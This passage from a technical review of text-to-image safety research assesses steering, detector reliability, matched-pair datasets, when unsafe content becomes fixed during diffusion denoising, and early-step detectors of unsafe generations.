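| Unsafe rate, random vector | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| FID, no steering | 29.2 | 34.5 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| FID, safety direction | 35.3 | 43.5 | 34.6 | 42.1 |
| FID, random vector | 31.8 | 36.6 | 42.1 | 45.8 |

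On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the random vector used as a control removed more than 40% of the flagged images. Much of the safety direction's apparent success on these models could therefore be a side effect of disturbing the text encoding.

These two models also provide the best evidence that the safety direction matters. The random vector damaged their images more than the safety direction did, yet it removed fewer unsafe ones, so general damage can't explain the whole effect. The FLUX.1 results look more impressive but are harder to interpret, because the random vector disturbed those images less than the safety direction did.

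Poppi and colleagues' results suggest that the text encoding contains a usable difference between safe and unsafe wording. They don't show what happens during denoising when the wording is harmless and only the picture looks prohibited.

### The encoder-direction test

Friedrich and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a better-designed control. They wanted to know whether a single direction in the text encoding was responsible for the unsafe images that their cleanest model still produced. The experiment had four steps:

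1. They encoded 400 safe prompts and 400 prompts from unsafe categories, and took the difference between the two averages as the "unsafe direction".
2. They generated images from 256 test prompts with 16 seeds each, using the unmodified encodings.
3. They repeated the run with the same prompts and seeds, but removed the unsafe direction from every encoding.
4. They repeated it once more, this time removing a random direction matched in size.

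| Condition | Unsafe rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 15.6% | ±1.1 points |
| Unsafe direction removed | 16.8% | ±1.2 points |
| Random direction removed | 15.4% | ±1.1 points |

Removing the supposedly unsafe direction didn't lower the rate of unsafe images, so a single direction of this kind doesn't account for the ones that remain. Removing one direction could still leave an unsafe meaning that the encoder spreads over several directions or represents in a more complicated way.

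The design matters more than the negative result. All three conditions share prompts and seeds, so easier prompts or more favorable starting noise can't explain differences between them. The random direction shows how much any change of that size would affect the rate. If the unsafe direction had lowered the rate and the random one had not, the result would have been informative.

The margins of error are somewhat too narrow for predicting the rate on new prompts. They match a calculation that treats all 4,096 images as independent, although there are 16 images per prompt. This matters less when comparing the three conditions, because they all use the same prompts.

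The same design would work for attention heads. Researchers could steer the selected heads and a matched random set on the same prompts and seeds, then report the unsafe rate and image quality for both.

### What the detectors count as prohibited

All these unsafe rates rely on automatic detectors, which also judge by appearance. The problem is easiest to see with nudity. Huang and colleagues break down what NudeNet found in the pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4:

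| Exposed body part | Visual synonyms (89 prompts) | I2P (300 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Female breast | 97 | 117 |
| Genitals, buttocks or anus | 19 | 31 |
| Armpits | 66 | 58 |
| Belly | 53 | 77 |
| Feet | 11 | 12 |
| Male chest | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 252 | 313 |

Of the 252 detections on visual synonyms, 136 were of armpits, bellies, feet or male chests. A picture of a swimmer could count as a successful attack even though many providers would allow it, so the 98% unsafe rate probably overstates how often these prompts produce nudity in the usual sense.

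The breakdown doesn't give the corrected rate, because one picture can contain several detections. A picture flagged for a bare belly may also show something that a stricter policy prohibits.

The broad definition also doesn't explain why synonyms scored higher than I2P prompts. The four milder categories make up 54% of detections for synonyms and 53% for I2P, so they inflate both counts by a similar proportion. Exposed female breasts alone appeared about 1.1 times per synonym prompt and 0.4 times per I2P prompt.

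A violence classifier may flag red paint as blood. Whether the image should be prohibited depends on the policy and on what a viewer can see. A provider may reasonably prohibit it if people who haven't read the prompt also take it for a bloody scene, because it will shock them whatever the model was asked to draw. If they can see that it's paint, the flag is a false positive.

Convergence towards the anchor is a correct warning in the first case, where the run ends in an image that viewers experience as prohibited content, but a false alarm in the second, where the final image is harmless. Huang and colleagues count both cases as unsafe in their violence rates.

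Their violence classifier also makes the argument partly circular. It feeds a picture's CLIP vector into a small network trained to recognise violence. If pictures of red paint and blood have nearly the same CLIP vector, the classifier will give them nearly the same score, and researchers would be using one measure of resemblance to confirm another.

Such classifiers often disagree with people. Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and compared three automatic classifiers with the agreed labels. OpenAI's moderation service matched the labels on 89.2% of the pictures, the classifier family that Huang and colleagues use for violence on 73.5%, and the Stable Diffusion safety checker on 59.0%.

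The 73.5% figure covers sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content together, so the figure for violence alone could be higher or lower. It also combines missed unsafe pictures with false alarms on safe ones. It therefore can't be used to correct the 65% unsafe rate for violence synonyms, but it shows that people need to check that rate.

Some detectors also do worse on generated images than on real ones. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compares classifiers on both using the F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on generated ones. NudeNet also did better on real images. The multi-headed classifier, which was trained only on generated unsafe images, did better on generated ones, so it may suit this work better than its overall agreement with people suggests.

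More capable models haven't removed the problem. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested three leading commercial models of the time on the UnsafeBench images. GPT-5.4 labelled 76.3% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 73.4%. The researchers' own detector reached 77.9%. In their main experiment, on harmless pictures that become harmful in combination, they note that red liquids, props and mannequins can be misread as food, art or medical scenes. Visual synonyms involve the reverse ambiguity, in which something harmless can look harmful.

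### Matched pairs in recent research

Several recent datasets pair safe and unsafe examples that are otherwise nearly the same. They come close to what a test of the resemblance explanation needs, but each lacks part of it:

| Dataset | What stays nearly the same | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyPairs | The picture, apart from the prohibited detail | Denoising runs from two matched prompts |
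| SSU-Bench | The picture or the prompt, apart from one local item | An image generator |
| SafeSteerDataset | The meaning of the prompt | Pictures matched for appearance |

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) began with unsafe photographs and used an image-editing model to remove only the feature that made each one unsafe. Automatic checks rejected 72% of the edits for changing the wrong things. The researchers then inspected the rest and rejected another 23%, which left 1,510 pairs, or 3,020 pictures.

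Even with a written policy, eight vision-language models had trouble telling the two pictures in a pair apart. The best model classified 73.0% of the pictures correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 68.1% on a more ordinary set of images. The most common mistake was to call both pictures safe. LLaVA 1.5 was more likely to make an error when the two pictures had more similar CLIP vectors.

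This is direct evidence that small visual changes can reverse a safety judgement while the pictures remain similar as measured by CLIP. It also suggests how to build pairs for studying trajectories. But these pictures are photographs and edited copies, so there are no ordinary generation runs to compare.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) goes further in isolating the cause of a safety judgement. It studies vision-language models, which judge pictures rather than generate them. Its dataset, SSU-Bench, has 57 pairs with the same picture and prompts that differ by one word, and another 60 with the same prompt and pictures that differ in one small region. The researchers made versions of the pictures in the second set that are identical outside the edited region, which covers a median of 2.65% of the picture.

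They also built 46 further text pairs after fixing all their analyses. Huang and colleagues' search for heads would benefit from the same precaution.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, matched the text of the prompts instead. Their SafeSteerDataset contains 2,300 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with high cosine similarity, including the 1,000 pairs that Poppi and colleagues used. Such pairs remove many differences in subject and setting, but the unsafe prompt still asks for something visibly different, so a difference between the two runs could come entirely from how the finished pictures look. Testing the resemblance explanation requires pairs of pictures that look alike but differ in whether people consider them prohibited.

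### A test that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would separate how a picture looks from whether people judge it prohibited. For bloody violence, that means generating four kinds of picture and measuring how closely each run resembles the anchor's:

| Finished picture | Expected similarity if appearance matters | Expected similarity if prohibited meaning matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bloody injury that looks like the anchor's picture | High | High |
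| Harmless red liquid in a similar-looking scene | High | Low |
| Injury that looks different, such as one in black and white | Low | High |
| Harmless scene that looks different | Low | Low |

The two explanations make different predictions only for the middle two rows. Most of the evidence from the visual-synonym experiment comes from comparing pictures like those in the first and last rows, where the predictions are the same.

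People would have to judge the finished pictures without seeing the prompts. At least two judges should label each picture, and the study should report how often they agree. Pictures they disagree on are worth keeping as a separate group, because they include those where paint is hard to tell from blood.

Matching the pictures by CLIP similarity alone could miss a small wound that appears in only one of them. Comparing their pixels and final latents as well would catch more such differences. The match will never be perfect, because people who see only the pictures can't give different labels to identical ones. The analysis should therefore test whether the human label predicts trajectory similarity after accounting for the similarity of the finished pictures.

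Both prompts in a pair should start from the same noise, and the comparison should cover several seeds. A second set of pairs could keep the prompt fixed and change the seed. In Friedrich and colleagues' test, 40% of prompts gave unsafe pictures with some seeds and safe ones with others. The text in such a pair is identical, so wording can't be the reason only one run ends in a prohibited picture. The starting noise differs, however, so these pairs would need their own baseline from pairs of safe pictures.

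The number of pairs also matters. Suppose researchers check which run in each matched pair is more similar to the anchor's. If prohibited meaning plays no part, the prohibited picture's run should be the more similar one about half the time. Researchers would need about 85 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 65%, with the usual 5% limit on false positives. With only five pairs, even a perfect result could happen by chance about 3% of the time, and a result with one exception would support almost no conclusion.

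Researchers should also test the selected heads on concepts that were not used to choose them. For example, they could test heads chosen with pictures of blood on bruises or on violence without visible injury. If the heads respond to harmless red liquids but not to violence without red in it, they probably encode colour. Responses to new kinds of violence would be much stronger evidence for a shared representation of harm. They would not show whether the representation also covers nudity, which has little in common with violence except that providers prohibit both.

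Finally, the researchers should intervene during generation. They could insert the selected heads' outputs from a harmless run into the run of its prohibited lookalike at chosen steps. If the injury disappeared while the colours and layout stayed the same, the heads would be contributing more than general appearance. Replacing the outputs of random heads, with changes of the same size, would show how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the backbone.

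## When during denoising the unsafe content is settled

Researchers disagree about when during denoising a picture becomes unsafe. Two studies place it near the start. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) reports that a picture still showed blood when the prompt was replaced after the first denoising step. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attention in FLUX.1-dev and concludes that harmful meaning passes from the text to the image in the first three of 28 steps.

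Two other studies point to a later moment. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) found that runs heading for hateful images can be reliably distinguished from harmless ones only at about step 46 of 50. *Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed features such as a person's age or occupation by reversing guidance in what it calls the mid-to-late stage. The timing may also vary by concept. *SDErasure* (Miao, Fang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) concludes that each concept depends on its own small set of critical steps.

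Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "settled". Some of the five studies measure when an observer can predict the outcome, some when the content is visible in a decoded preview, and some when a change to the text or the guidance stops making a difference. These moments can be far apart in the same run. In another sense, which none of the studies measures, the image is settled before the first step if the sampler is deterministic and the prompt is fixed, because the starting noise then determines the result.

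### Predicting the outcome

Wukong is a classifier that uses activations from the backbone partway through a run. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that it scores a random unsafe run higher than a random safe one, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was already above 0.7 at step 1 on three sets of prompts, and it peaked within the first 10 of 50 steps.

The score at step 1 is weak evidence that the picture is already decided. OpenAI's moderation model, reading only the prompts, had an AUC between 0.78 and 0.84 on the same three sets. The backbone's activations at step 1 contain information from the prompt, so a classifier could reach 0.7 from the wording alone. At step 10, Wukong's AUC was between 0.88 and 0.95, higher than any text filter's. Some of that advantage probably comes from the emerging picture, and some from training on prompts like those in one of the test sets.

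Comparing different seeds for the same prompt would remove the effect of wording. Liu and colleagues have suitable data, because they generated ten images for each of 7,640 prompts. About 54% of the images were unsafe, and 90% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe image, so many prompts must have given both safe and unsafe images. If a classifier could pick out the unsafe seeds for a single prompt at step 1, the outcome would already be predictable from the starting noise and the prompt. Their published scores combine different prompts, so they don't show whether this is possible.

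The FLUX.1 study has a similar limitation. Yang and colleagues compared activations at the first step with stored activations from finished pictures of a concept. For a named celebrity, the highest similarity was 0.58, against 0.19 for unrelated everyday pictures. For a named painter's style, it was 0.49 against 0.22. But the prompts included the name, and FLUX.1's joint attention mixes text into the image activations from the first step, so the similarity may reflect the name in the prompt more than anything in the picture.

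### Seeing it in a preview

The late date in *TIDIER* comes from looking at previews. The system decodes the unfinished latent, computes the preview's CLIP vector, and compares it with stored vectors for hateful and harmless concepts. It also takes some evidence from the prompt into account. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion XL at six points in a 50-step run. The last column of this table is a calculation based on Stable Diffusion 1's noise schedule and gives the approximate weight of the noise in the latent, √(1 − a):

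| Step checked | Harmful runs detected | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69% | 0.49 |
| 42 | 80% | 0.43 |
| 44 | 88% | 0.36 |
| 46 | 93% | 0.28 |
| 47 | 94% | 0.24 |
| 48 | 95% | 0.19 |

The detection rate rises as the noise fades, as it would if the hateful content had been there all along behind the noise. By the paper's formula, the preview is decoded directly from the noisy latent. An estimate of the clean image would remove most of that noise and should be readable earlier, since Han and Lee found such an estimate already close to the finished picture with 15 of 50 steps left.

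The sweep also can't show when harmful and harmless runs first become separable, because it starts at step 40 and reports the detection rate for harmful runs at each step but not the false alarm rate. If noise lowers the similarity scores of all previews, a fixed threshold will miss more harmful runs early on, even when they still score higher than the harmless ones. A separate plot in the paper shows the two groups overlapping early, but it uses the same kind of preview.

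Hateful images may be especially hard to detect from a preview. Many of the test prompts pair an identity group with an object or action, and neither is offensive alone. The preview has to show both clearly enough for CLIP to recognise the combination, whereas a large area of bare skin or blood might be recognisable in a rougher preview.

So *TIDIER* identifies when its own previews become readable, and visual resemblance alone can explain delayed convergence. Neither finding contradicts the claim that the content is decided early.

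### Changing the outcome

The disagreement is over how long the picture can still be changed. Wukong illustrates its position with one example, which uses a prompt describing a bloody scene for the first step and a prompt about a dog on grass for the remaining steps. The finished picture still contained blood.

A single step can in principle have this much influence. With 50 DDIM steps on Stable Diffusion 1's schedule, the first step passes on about 12% of any change in the predicted noise to the next latent, while a step halfway through passes on about 6%. Guidance then multiplies the prompt's share of that change. But the example uses only one pair of prompts and one starting latent, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often the blood survives. Early steps fix broad areas of colour, so a large red patch could also survive and look like blood whatever the second prompt describes.

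*TIDIER* contains a larger test of the same idea, although its purpose was to repair images. When the system detects harm at step 46, it takes the latent back to the noise level of step 18 and denoises it again with a less harmful prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harm score for 800 harmful prompts changed as follows:

| Prompt used | Harm score of the finished image |
|---|---|
| Original prompt throughout | 0.86 |
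| Repaired prompt from step 18 | 0.62 |
| Repaired prompt from the start | 0.55 |

Changing the prompt at step 18 therefore achieved about three-quarters of the reduction from using the repaired prompt from the start. If the first step had settled the content, a change at step 18 should have done almost nothing. The comparison is approximate because the prompt used after rewinding has an extra neutral phrase, and the harm score is the system's own and partly depends on the prompt. Still, the comparison covers hundreds of runs and suggests that the prompt keeps much of its influence for at least the first third of the run.

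ANT, the method in *Set You Straight*, pushes harder than a change of prompt. It applies guidance as usual at first, then reverses its sign after a chosen step, so that guidance pushes the picture away from the prompt. The effect depends on when the sign changes in a 50-step run:

- After 5 steps, the structure of the picture breaks down.
- After 15 steps, the picture still looks natural, but the person's occupation, gender or age changes.
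- After 25 steps, only fine details change.

The useful change comes after only 30% of the steps, so it doesn't support late settlement, despite the label "mid-to-late". At that point, the image's share of the latent's variance, a, is about 0.08 on Stable Diffusion 1's schedule. Halfway through, even reversed guidance can no longer change a person's apparent age. These results come from a few example pictures of ordinary people, so the exact steps may not apply to nudity or violence.

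Li and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop drawing 100 celebrities. A face classifier still recognised the erased celebrities in 2% of portraits when the basic erasing objective was used at every denoising step, and in 3% when it was used only in the mid-to-late steps, compared with 96% for the original model. This result can't establish which steps removed the faces, because the same weights run at every step, and Li and colleagues found that training on the later steps also altered the model's early predictions.

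### What attention to the text can and can't date

Yang and colleagues averaged FLUX.1-dev's attention scores over ten varied prompts. In the network's later blocks, attention from the text to the image was strongest during the first three steps. After that, image positions attended mostly to one another.

This shows when the model uses text in general, since the averages don't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Attention scores also don't measure how much the text changes the picture, so a small amount of attention could still matter after the first three steps.

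Their intervention is more informative. It finds patches of the image whose activations resemble those in known unsafe pictures, and replaces almost all the information in those patches with random noise. They compared doing this only in the early steps with doing it throughout the run:

| Concept | No intervention | Early steps only | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 43.2% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
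| Blood | 68% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Weapons | 72% | 40% | 35.5% |
| Pikachu, a cartoon character | 100% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The percentages are the share of images that still contained the concept, measured by NudeNet for nudity and by CLIP similarity for the other concepts. Acting early removed most of the nudity, so the early steps clearly matter. Acting at every step removed more, so the early steps don't account for everything. However, the later noise may remove details that were already finished, in which case its effect doesn't show when those details were determined.

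The later steps made a large difference for blood but little for weapons. This may be because the shape of a weapon is fixed early while the texture of blood keeps developing, or because the method was less accurate at finding weapons than blood. There were only 99 prompts each for blood, weapons and Pikachu, so the small change for weapons is about four or five images and could be chance.

### How a few steps can decide a feature

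Theorists call the period in which a feature becomes fixed its critical window. A simple two-class example shows why these windows exist and why they differ between features.

Suppose that every picture belongs to class A or class B. In n of the latent's numbers, class A has m added and class B has m subtracted. All other variation has a variance of 1, and so does the noise. The total strength of the feature is M = m√n. At image share a, the log-odds that an unfinished latent belongs to class A are

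log-odds(A) = log-odds from the prompt + 2 · √a · M · y

Here y is the sum of the n affected numbers, divided by √n. For a latent from class A, the second term averages 2aM². This average starts near zero and grows as the picture emerges, while the prompt's term stays the same.

A large feature, such as the overall layout, might shift 10,000 numbers by 0.1 each, which gives it a strength of M = 10. A prompt that favours class B by nine to one contributes 2.2 to the log-odds against class A. The latent's own evidence for class A averages 2 at a = 0.01, so the prompt can easily change the outcome, but it averages 18 at a = 0.09, where the prompt has little effect.

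Now compare this with a smaller feature that shifts 100 numbers by 0.4 each, for which M = 4. Imagine taking a finished picture from class A, adding noise until the image share is a, and letting an ideal model denoise it again with fresh noise at every step and a prompt that favours neither class. The chance of getting class A again is:

| Image share a | Approximate step of 50 | Large feature | Small feature |
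|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 78% | 57% |
| 0.04 | 10 | 97% | 71% |
| 0.09 | 15 | over 99% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 24 | over 99% | 97% |
| 0.56 | 34 | over 99% | over 99% |

The model settles the large feature almost entirely in the first ten steps and the small one mostly between steps 5 and 25. For either feature, going from 60% to 97% takes a sixteenfold increase in a, while a grows about two-hundredfold over a whole run on this schedule. The latent holds too little evidence to favour either class before the window, and after it the evidence is too strong for the prompt to change the result.

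Real pictures have many features, and a trained backbone only approximates the ideal model. Strong guidance can also do more than this example's fixed prompt term. Even so, the pattern resembles ANT's results, where reversing guidance after 5 steps broke the layout, after 15 steps changed a person's attributes, and after 25 steps changed only details.

The example also suggests why Miao and colleagues find different critical steps for different concepts. They choose the steps with a diffusion classifier, which tests how much better the backbone predicts the noise in a latent when given the concept's name. In the two-class case, the name improves the prediction most inside the window. Before the window, the feature is too faint to affect the prediction much, and after it, the class is already clear from the latent. By training only on the selected steps and adding terms that protect image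 quality, Miao and colleagues lowered the FID from 9.51 to 6.74 while still removing the target concept. The better FID is consistent with concept-specific windows, but the protective terms may account for some of it.

Different parts of an image's unsafe content are probably settled at different points in denoising. In a bloody scene, the arrangement of bodies might be fixed within a few steps, the red areas soon after, and the details that distinguish a wound from spilled paint much later. A study of layout and a study of wounds could therefore correctly report different timings for the same image.

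One direct disagreement remains, about whether changing the prompt after the first step can still remove unsafe content. In Wukong's example, a new prompt after the first step failed to remove the blood, while in *TIDIER* a new prompt at step 18 still removed much of the measured harm. The two studies used different concepts and measures, and Wukong's result is a single example. Researchers could resolve this by switching between matched safe and unsafe prompts after 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 25 steps, in both directions and with many seeds, and having people label the finished images. They could then plot, for each concept, how often the image matches the second prompt at each switching step.

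### Does taking fewer steps make images less safe?

If early steps decide so much, making them coarser might change how often the model produces unsafe images. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tested this in two ways.

They first generated 200 images for each model and step count from a single suggestive prompt, reusing the same seeds. They then measured how similar each image's CLIP vector was to that of the word "nudity". For FLUX.1-dev, average similarity rose from 0.239 with 50 steps to 0.261 with 8. For SD3.5 Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, it rose from 0.231 with 8 steps to 0.248 with one. These averages don't show how many more images contained nudity.

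The second test used 1,000 explicit prompts with five images each, and counted images that NudeNet flagged. Ziv and Sharif compared each model's default number of steps with 16. Two of the four models had received further training to suppress nudity, with methods called ESD and EraseAnything:

| Model | Default steps | Unsafe rate at default | Unsafe rate at 16 steps | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
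| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 24.9% | 2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50 | 25.6% | 28.1% | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with ESD | 28 | 8.2% | 8.6% | 5% |
| FLUX.1-dev with EraseAnything | 50 | 8.2% | 10.0% | 23% |

Ziv and Sharif summarise this as an average relative rise of about 10%, but the average absolute rise is only 1.3 percentage points. The changes of 0.4 and 0.6 points for the two Stable Diffusion models could easily be chance. The rises of 1.8 and 2.5 points for the FLUX.1 models are more convincing, although these models also had the larger cut in steps. All the prompts were explicit, so the effect on safe-looking prompts is unknown.

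It is also unclear whether the shorter path itself matters. With fewer steps, the sampler makes larger jumps and usually ends at a different picture, even with the same seed. That picture may have a plainer background, a closer view of the body or less detail, and any of these could change what NudeNet or CLIP detects. The step count changes both the path and the finished image, so neither test separates their effects.

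The path could plausibly matter because early predictions are averages over many possible pictures, and a large first step moves further toward that average before the model can correct it. With an explicit prompt, the average picture is probably explicit too. To test this, researchers could keep the total at 16 steps but vary their spacing, with small steps early and large ones late in one condition and the reverse in the other. If large early steps raised the unsafe rate and large late steps didn't, the critical windows would be a likely explanation.

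Models built for speed show a larger difference. SD3.5 Turbo, running for 4 steps, had an unsafe rate of 32.3% on the explicit prompts, compared with 24.3% for the 28-step model it was trained to imitate. A fast version of FLUX.1-dev that Ziv and Sharif trained had a rate of 32.8%, compared with 25.6% for the original. The fast models have different weights from the originals as well as fewer steps, so the extra training may explain their higher rates.

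The early steps may also matter more in some fast models. Ziv and Sharif made small random changes to latents and measured how much the predicted velocity changed. FLUX.1-schnell was typically 4.8 times as sensitive as FLUX.1-dev, and it was most sensitive when the latent was nearly pure noise. In a run of four equal steps, the first step covers about as much of the schedule as the first 12 steps of a 50-step run. In the two-class example, the large feature would be almost decided before anyone could inspect the first intermediate latent.

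## Detecting unsafe content in unfinished images

If the early steps fix much of a picture, a detector should be able to recognise unsafe content before the last step. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Seeing It Before It Happens* with IGD, a classifier that examines the predicted noise. Other detectors use different data from the unfinished image. They include Wukong, FlowGuard, Han and Lee's latent probe, and the detector that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built at Alibaba and describe in *InGuard*.

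These detectors may be picking up the wording of the prompt rather than responding to the picture, and high accuracy alone doesn't rule this out. A detector has to outperform a text classifier trained on the same prompts to show that the unfinished image adds information. It would also have to outperform a classifier that examines finished images to show that the trajectory contains something the finished image doesn't.

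The five detectors differ in what they learn from and when they act:

| Detector | Input | When it acts | Source of the labels | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | The dataset each prompt came from | COCO captions |
| Wukong | U-Net activations | Step 10 of 50 | AI models' judgements of the final image | COCO captions, and safe images from risky prompts |
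| FlowGuard | Rough decoding of the latent | Step 20 of 50 | Judgements of the final image, by an AI model for training and by people for testing | Safe images from the same pool of prompts |
| InGuard | Clean-image estimate, not decoded | After 44–50% of the steps | An AI model's judgement of the final image | Ordinary and borderline prompts |
| Han and Lee's probe | Clean-image estimate, not decoded | Every 4 or 5 steps | Two detectors' scores for the decoded estimate | COCO captions |

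### Predicted noise at step 5

IGD passes all 16,384 numbers of Stable Diffusion 1.5's predicted noise to a five-layer neural network, which classifies the run as safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 I2P prompts labelled unsafe and 1,400 COCO captions labelled safe. It was right 91.0% of the time in a test on new prompts from the same two sources, and 93.9% of the time in a second test on adversarial prompts and COCO captions. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the prompts labelled unsafe, it wrongly flagged 26.1% of the captions in the first test and 7.4% in the second. Stopping a run at step 5 skips 90% of the denoising steps.

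The labels are a serious problem because many I2P prompts produce harmless images. When Liu and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion XL, they classified only 32% of the images as unsafe. If the rate is similar for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a detector that predicted every final image perfectly would flag about 32% of the I2P prompts and none of the captions. By IGD's labels, its accuracy would be only about (32% + 100%) / 2 = 66%. IGD's 91% accuracy therefore can't measure how well it predicts unsafe images.

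IGD may instead have learned to tell the two sources apart. A classifier could separate I2P's fantasy paintings from COCO's street scenes without recognising anything unsafe. In a preliminary test, the noise for prompts about bicycles and boats formed separate clusters, so it does contain information about a picture's subject.

Accuracy also changed across steps in an odd way for a detector of emerging content, falling from 91.0% at step 5 to 80.8% at step 15, then recovering to 90.3% at step 50. A classifier that depended on the picture might be expected to improve as the picture became clearer, although this isn't certain because the predicted noise shows the picture only indirectly.

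IGD classified 91.0% of the unmodified prompts correctly, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's moderation service, a text filter. Much of that gap comes from the service's threshold. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for IGD. On the adversarial prompts, IGD had an AUC of 0.98, and the best text-based filter had 0.97.

Even these smaller gaps come from a comparison that favours IGD, which had trained on prompts from I2P and COCO, while the text filters were ready-made. The comparison doesn't include a text classifier trained on the same 2,800 prompts, so the results don't show that the noise provides any information beyond the prompts' wording. The test also contains no hard negatives.

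### Activations at step 10

Wukong's labels are much better suited to the task because Liu and colleagues labelled each image separately, so the same prompt can be a safe example with one seed and an unsafe one with another. A detector therefore can't classify every image correctly just by recognising the source of its prompt. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's moderation model to label the images, and checked about 10% of them by hand.

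Wukong's detector reuses part of the U-Net's last cross-attention layer but swaps the usual roles of text and image. It encodes one word for each of seven prohibited categories and uses these words as queries to find matching image positions. A small trained network then turns the collected features into seven probabilities. Replacing the matching with a plain average over all positions lowered accuracy on Wukong's own test set from 94.5% to 85.9%.

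Wukong trained on one set of prompts and was then applied to two others:

| Test set | Accuracy | AUC | AUC of the best text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own prompts | 94.5% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| I2P | 85.8% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| CoPro | 92.3% | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The I2P result is the most conservative estimate of how well Wukong works on unfamiliar prompts. On I2P, AUC is more informative than accuracy because labeling every image safe would already be about 68% accurate. Liu and colleagues report precision and recall but no false-positive rate.

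CoPro, a set of prompts written by a language model, comes closer to a test with hard negatives. Its safe prompts are unsafe ones with the offending terms replaced, so much of the wording stays the same. But the images generated from them may not look alike, so a detector that can separate them may still mistake red paint for blood.

On three sets of adversarial prompts, Wukong's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.92, while the best text filter's was between 0.58 and 0.65. Attackers wrote these prompts to get past text filters, so the filters' low scores are expected, but Wukong's scores show that it still works when the wording is misleading. As with IGD, part of its advantage over the text filters may come from its training.

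Liu and colleagues also describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they explain in their appendix that they made no direct comparison. They argue instead that Wukong is faster. Running it to step 10 takes about 1.9 seconds on their hardware, while they say a full generation followed by an image filter takes over 10 seconds. Their timings for the separate components add up to about 7.9 seconds for a 50-step generation, so the filter would have to account for the rest.

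### Rough previews from nine backbones

IGD and Wukong each need a new classifier for every backbone. FlowGuard, by Yang and colleagues (a different group from IGD's), uses one classifier for nine backbones. It first converts every model's latent into the same kind of small picture through a three-stage process.

The first stage replaces the decoder with a linear map:

preview = W · z + b

Here z is the latent, and W and b are numbers fitted separately for each model so that the preview resembles the real decoder's output. The preview is a blurry 128 by 128 picture with inaccurate colours. The smallest map has 12 parameters, which would be enough for one weight per colour for each of four latent channels, given three colours. About 100 pairs of latents and images, without safety labels, are enough to fit a usable map.

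Next, a low-pass filter splits the preview into patterns of different sizes, deletes the finest ones and reassembles the rest. This helps because random noise is spread over patterns of every size, while most of a picture's content is in the coarse ones. The filter can also remove small details that matter, such as a minor wound.

One image classifier is trained on easy examples before hard ones. Its first training stage uses previews from steps 30 to 49, when little noise remains, and its last uses steps 20 to 30. A version trained without this progression peaked at an F1 score of 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49. The full version rose from 0.75 on the earliest previews to 0.95 on the latest.

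The labels come from the final images. An AI model labelled the training images and people labelled the test images. At step 20, the results for six of the nine models were:

| Model | Used in training | Accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 90% | 88% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 86% | 89% | 17% |
| PixArt | Yes | 87% | 94% | 21% |
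| Stable Diffusion XL | No | 74% | 66% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 80% | 65% | 9% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 83% | 87% | 28% |

The figures in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision, recall and test counts, which aren't fully consistent with each other. The detector also works on models it wasn't trained on, but unevenly. It misses about a third of the unsafe images from two of these models and wrongly flags more than a quarter of the safe images from another.

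Yang and colleagues report that FlowGuard's F1 score is more than 30% higher than those of existing detectors. They ran the existing detectors, without retraining, on the noisy previews, and one flagged every preview from every model. The comparison doesn't show how well these detectors would have done on the finished images. FlowGuard improves at later steps, which suggests that waiting helps considerably.

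FlowGuard might do better at step 20 if it decoded the clean-image estimate. Instead, it decodes the noisy latent directly, as *TIDIER* does. On Stable Diffusion 1's schedule, the noise in that latent has a weight of about 0.92 at step 20, and the image only 0.40.

Stopping at step 20 avoids 60% of the denoising steps. The paper also reports larger reductions, with time falling from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by 97%, but these apply only to turning latents into previews.

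The safe and unsafe test images both come from one pool of about 4,000 prompts collected for a toxicity category, so the safe images are harder to recognise as safe than COCO photographs. The pool mixes suggestive, gory and harmless descriptions, and there are no separate results for safe-looking prompts or hard negatives.

### Comparing unfinished and finished images

Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of image network twice, once on finished pictures and once on clean-image estimates from partway through denoising, a comparison the other studies lack. The second version works on the latent without decoding it.

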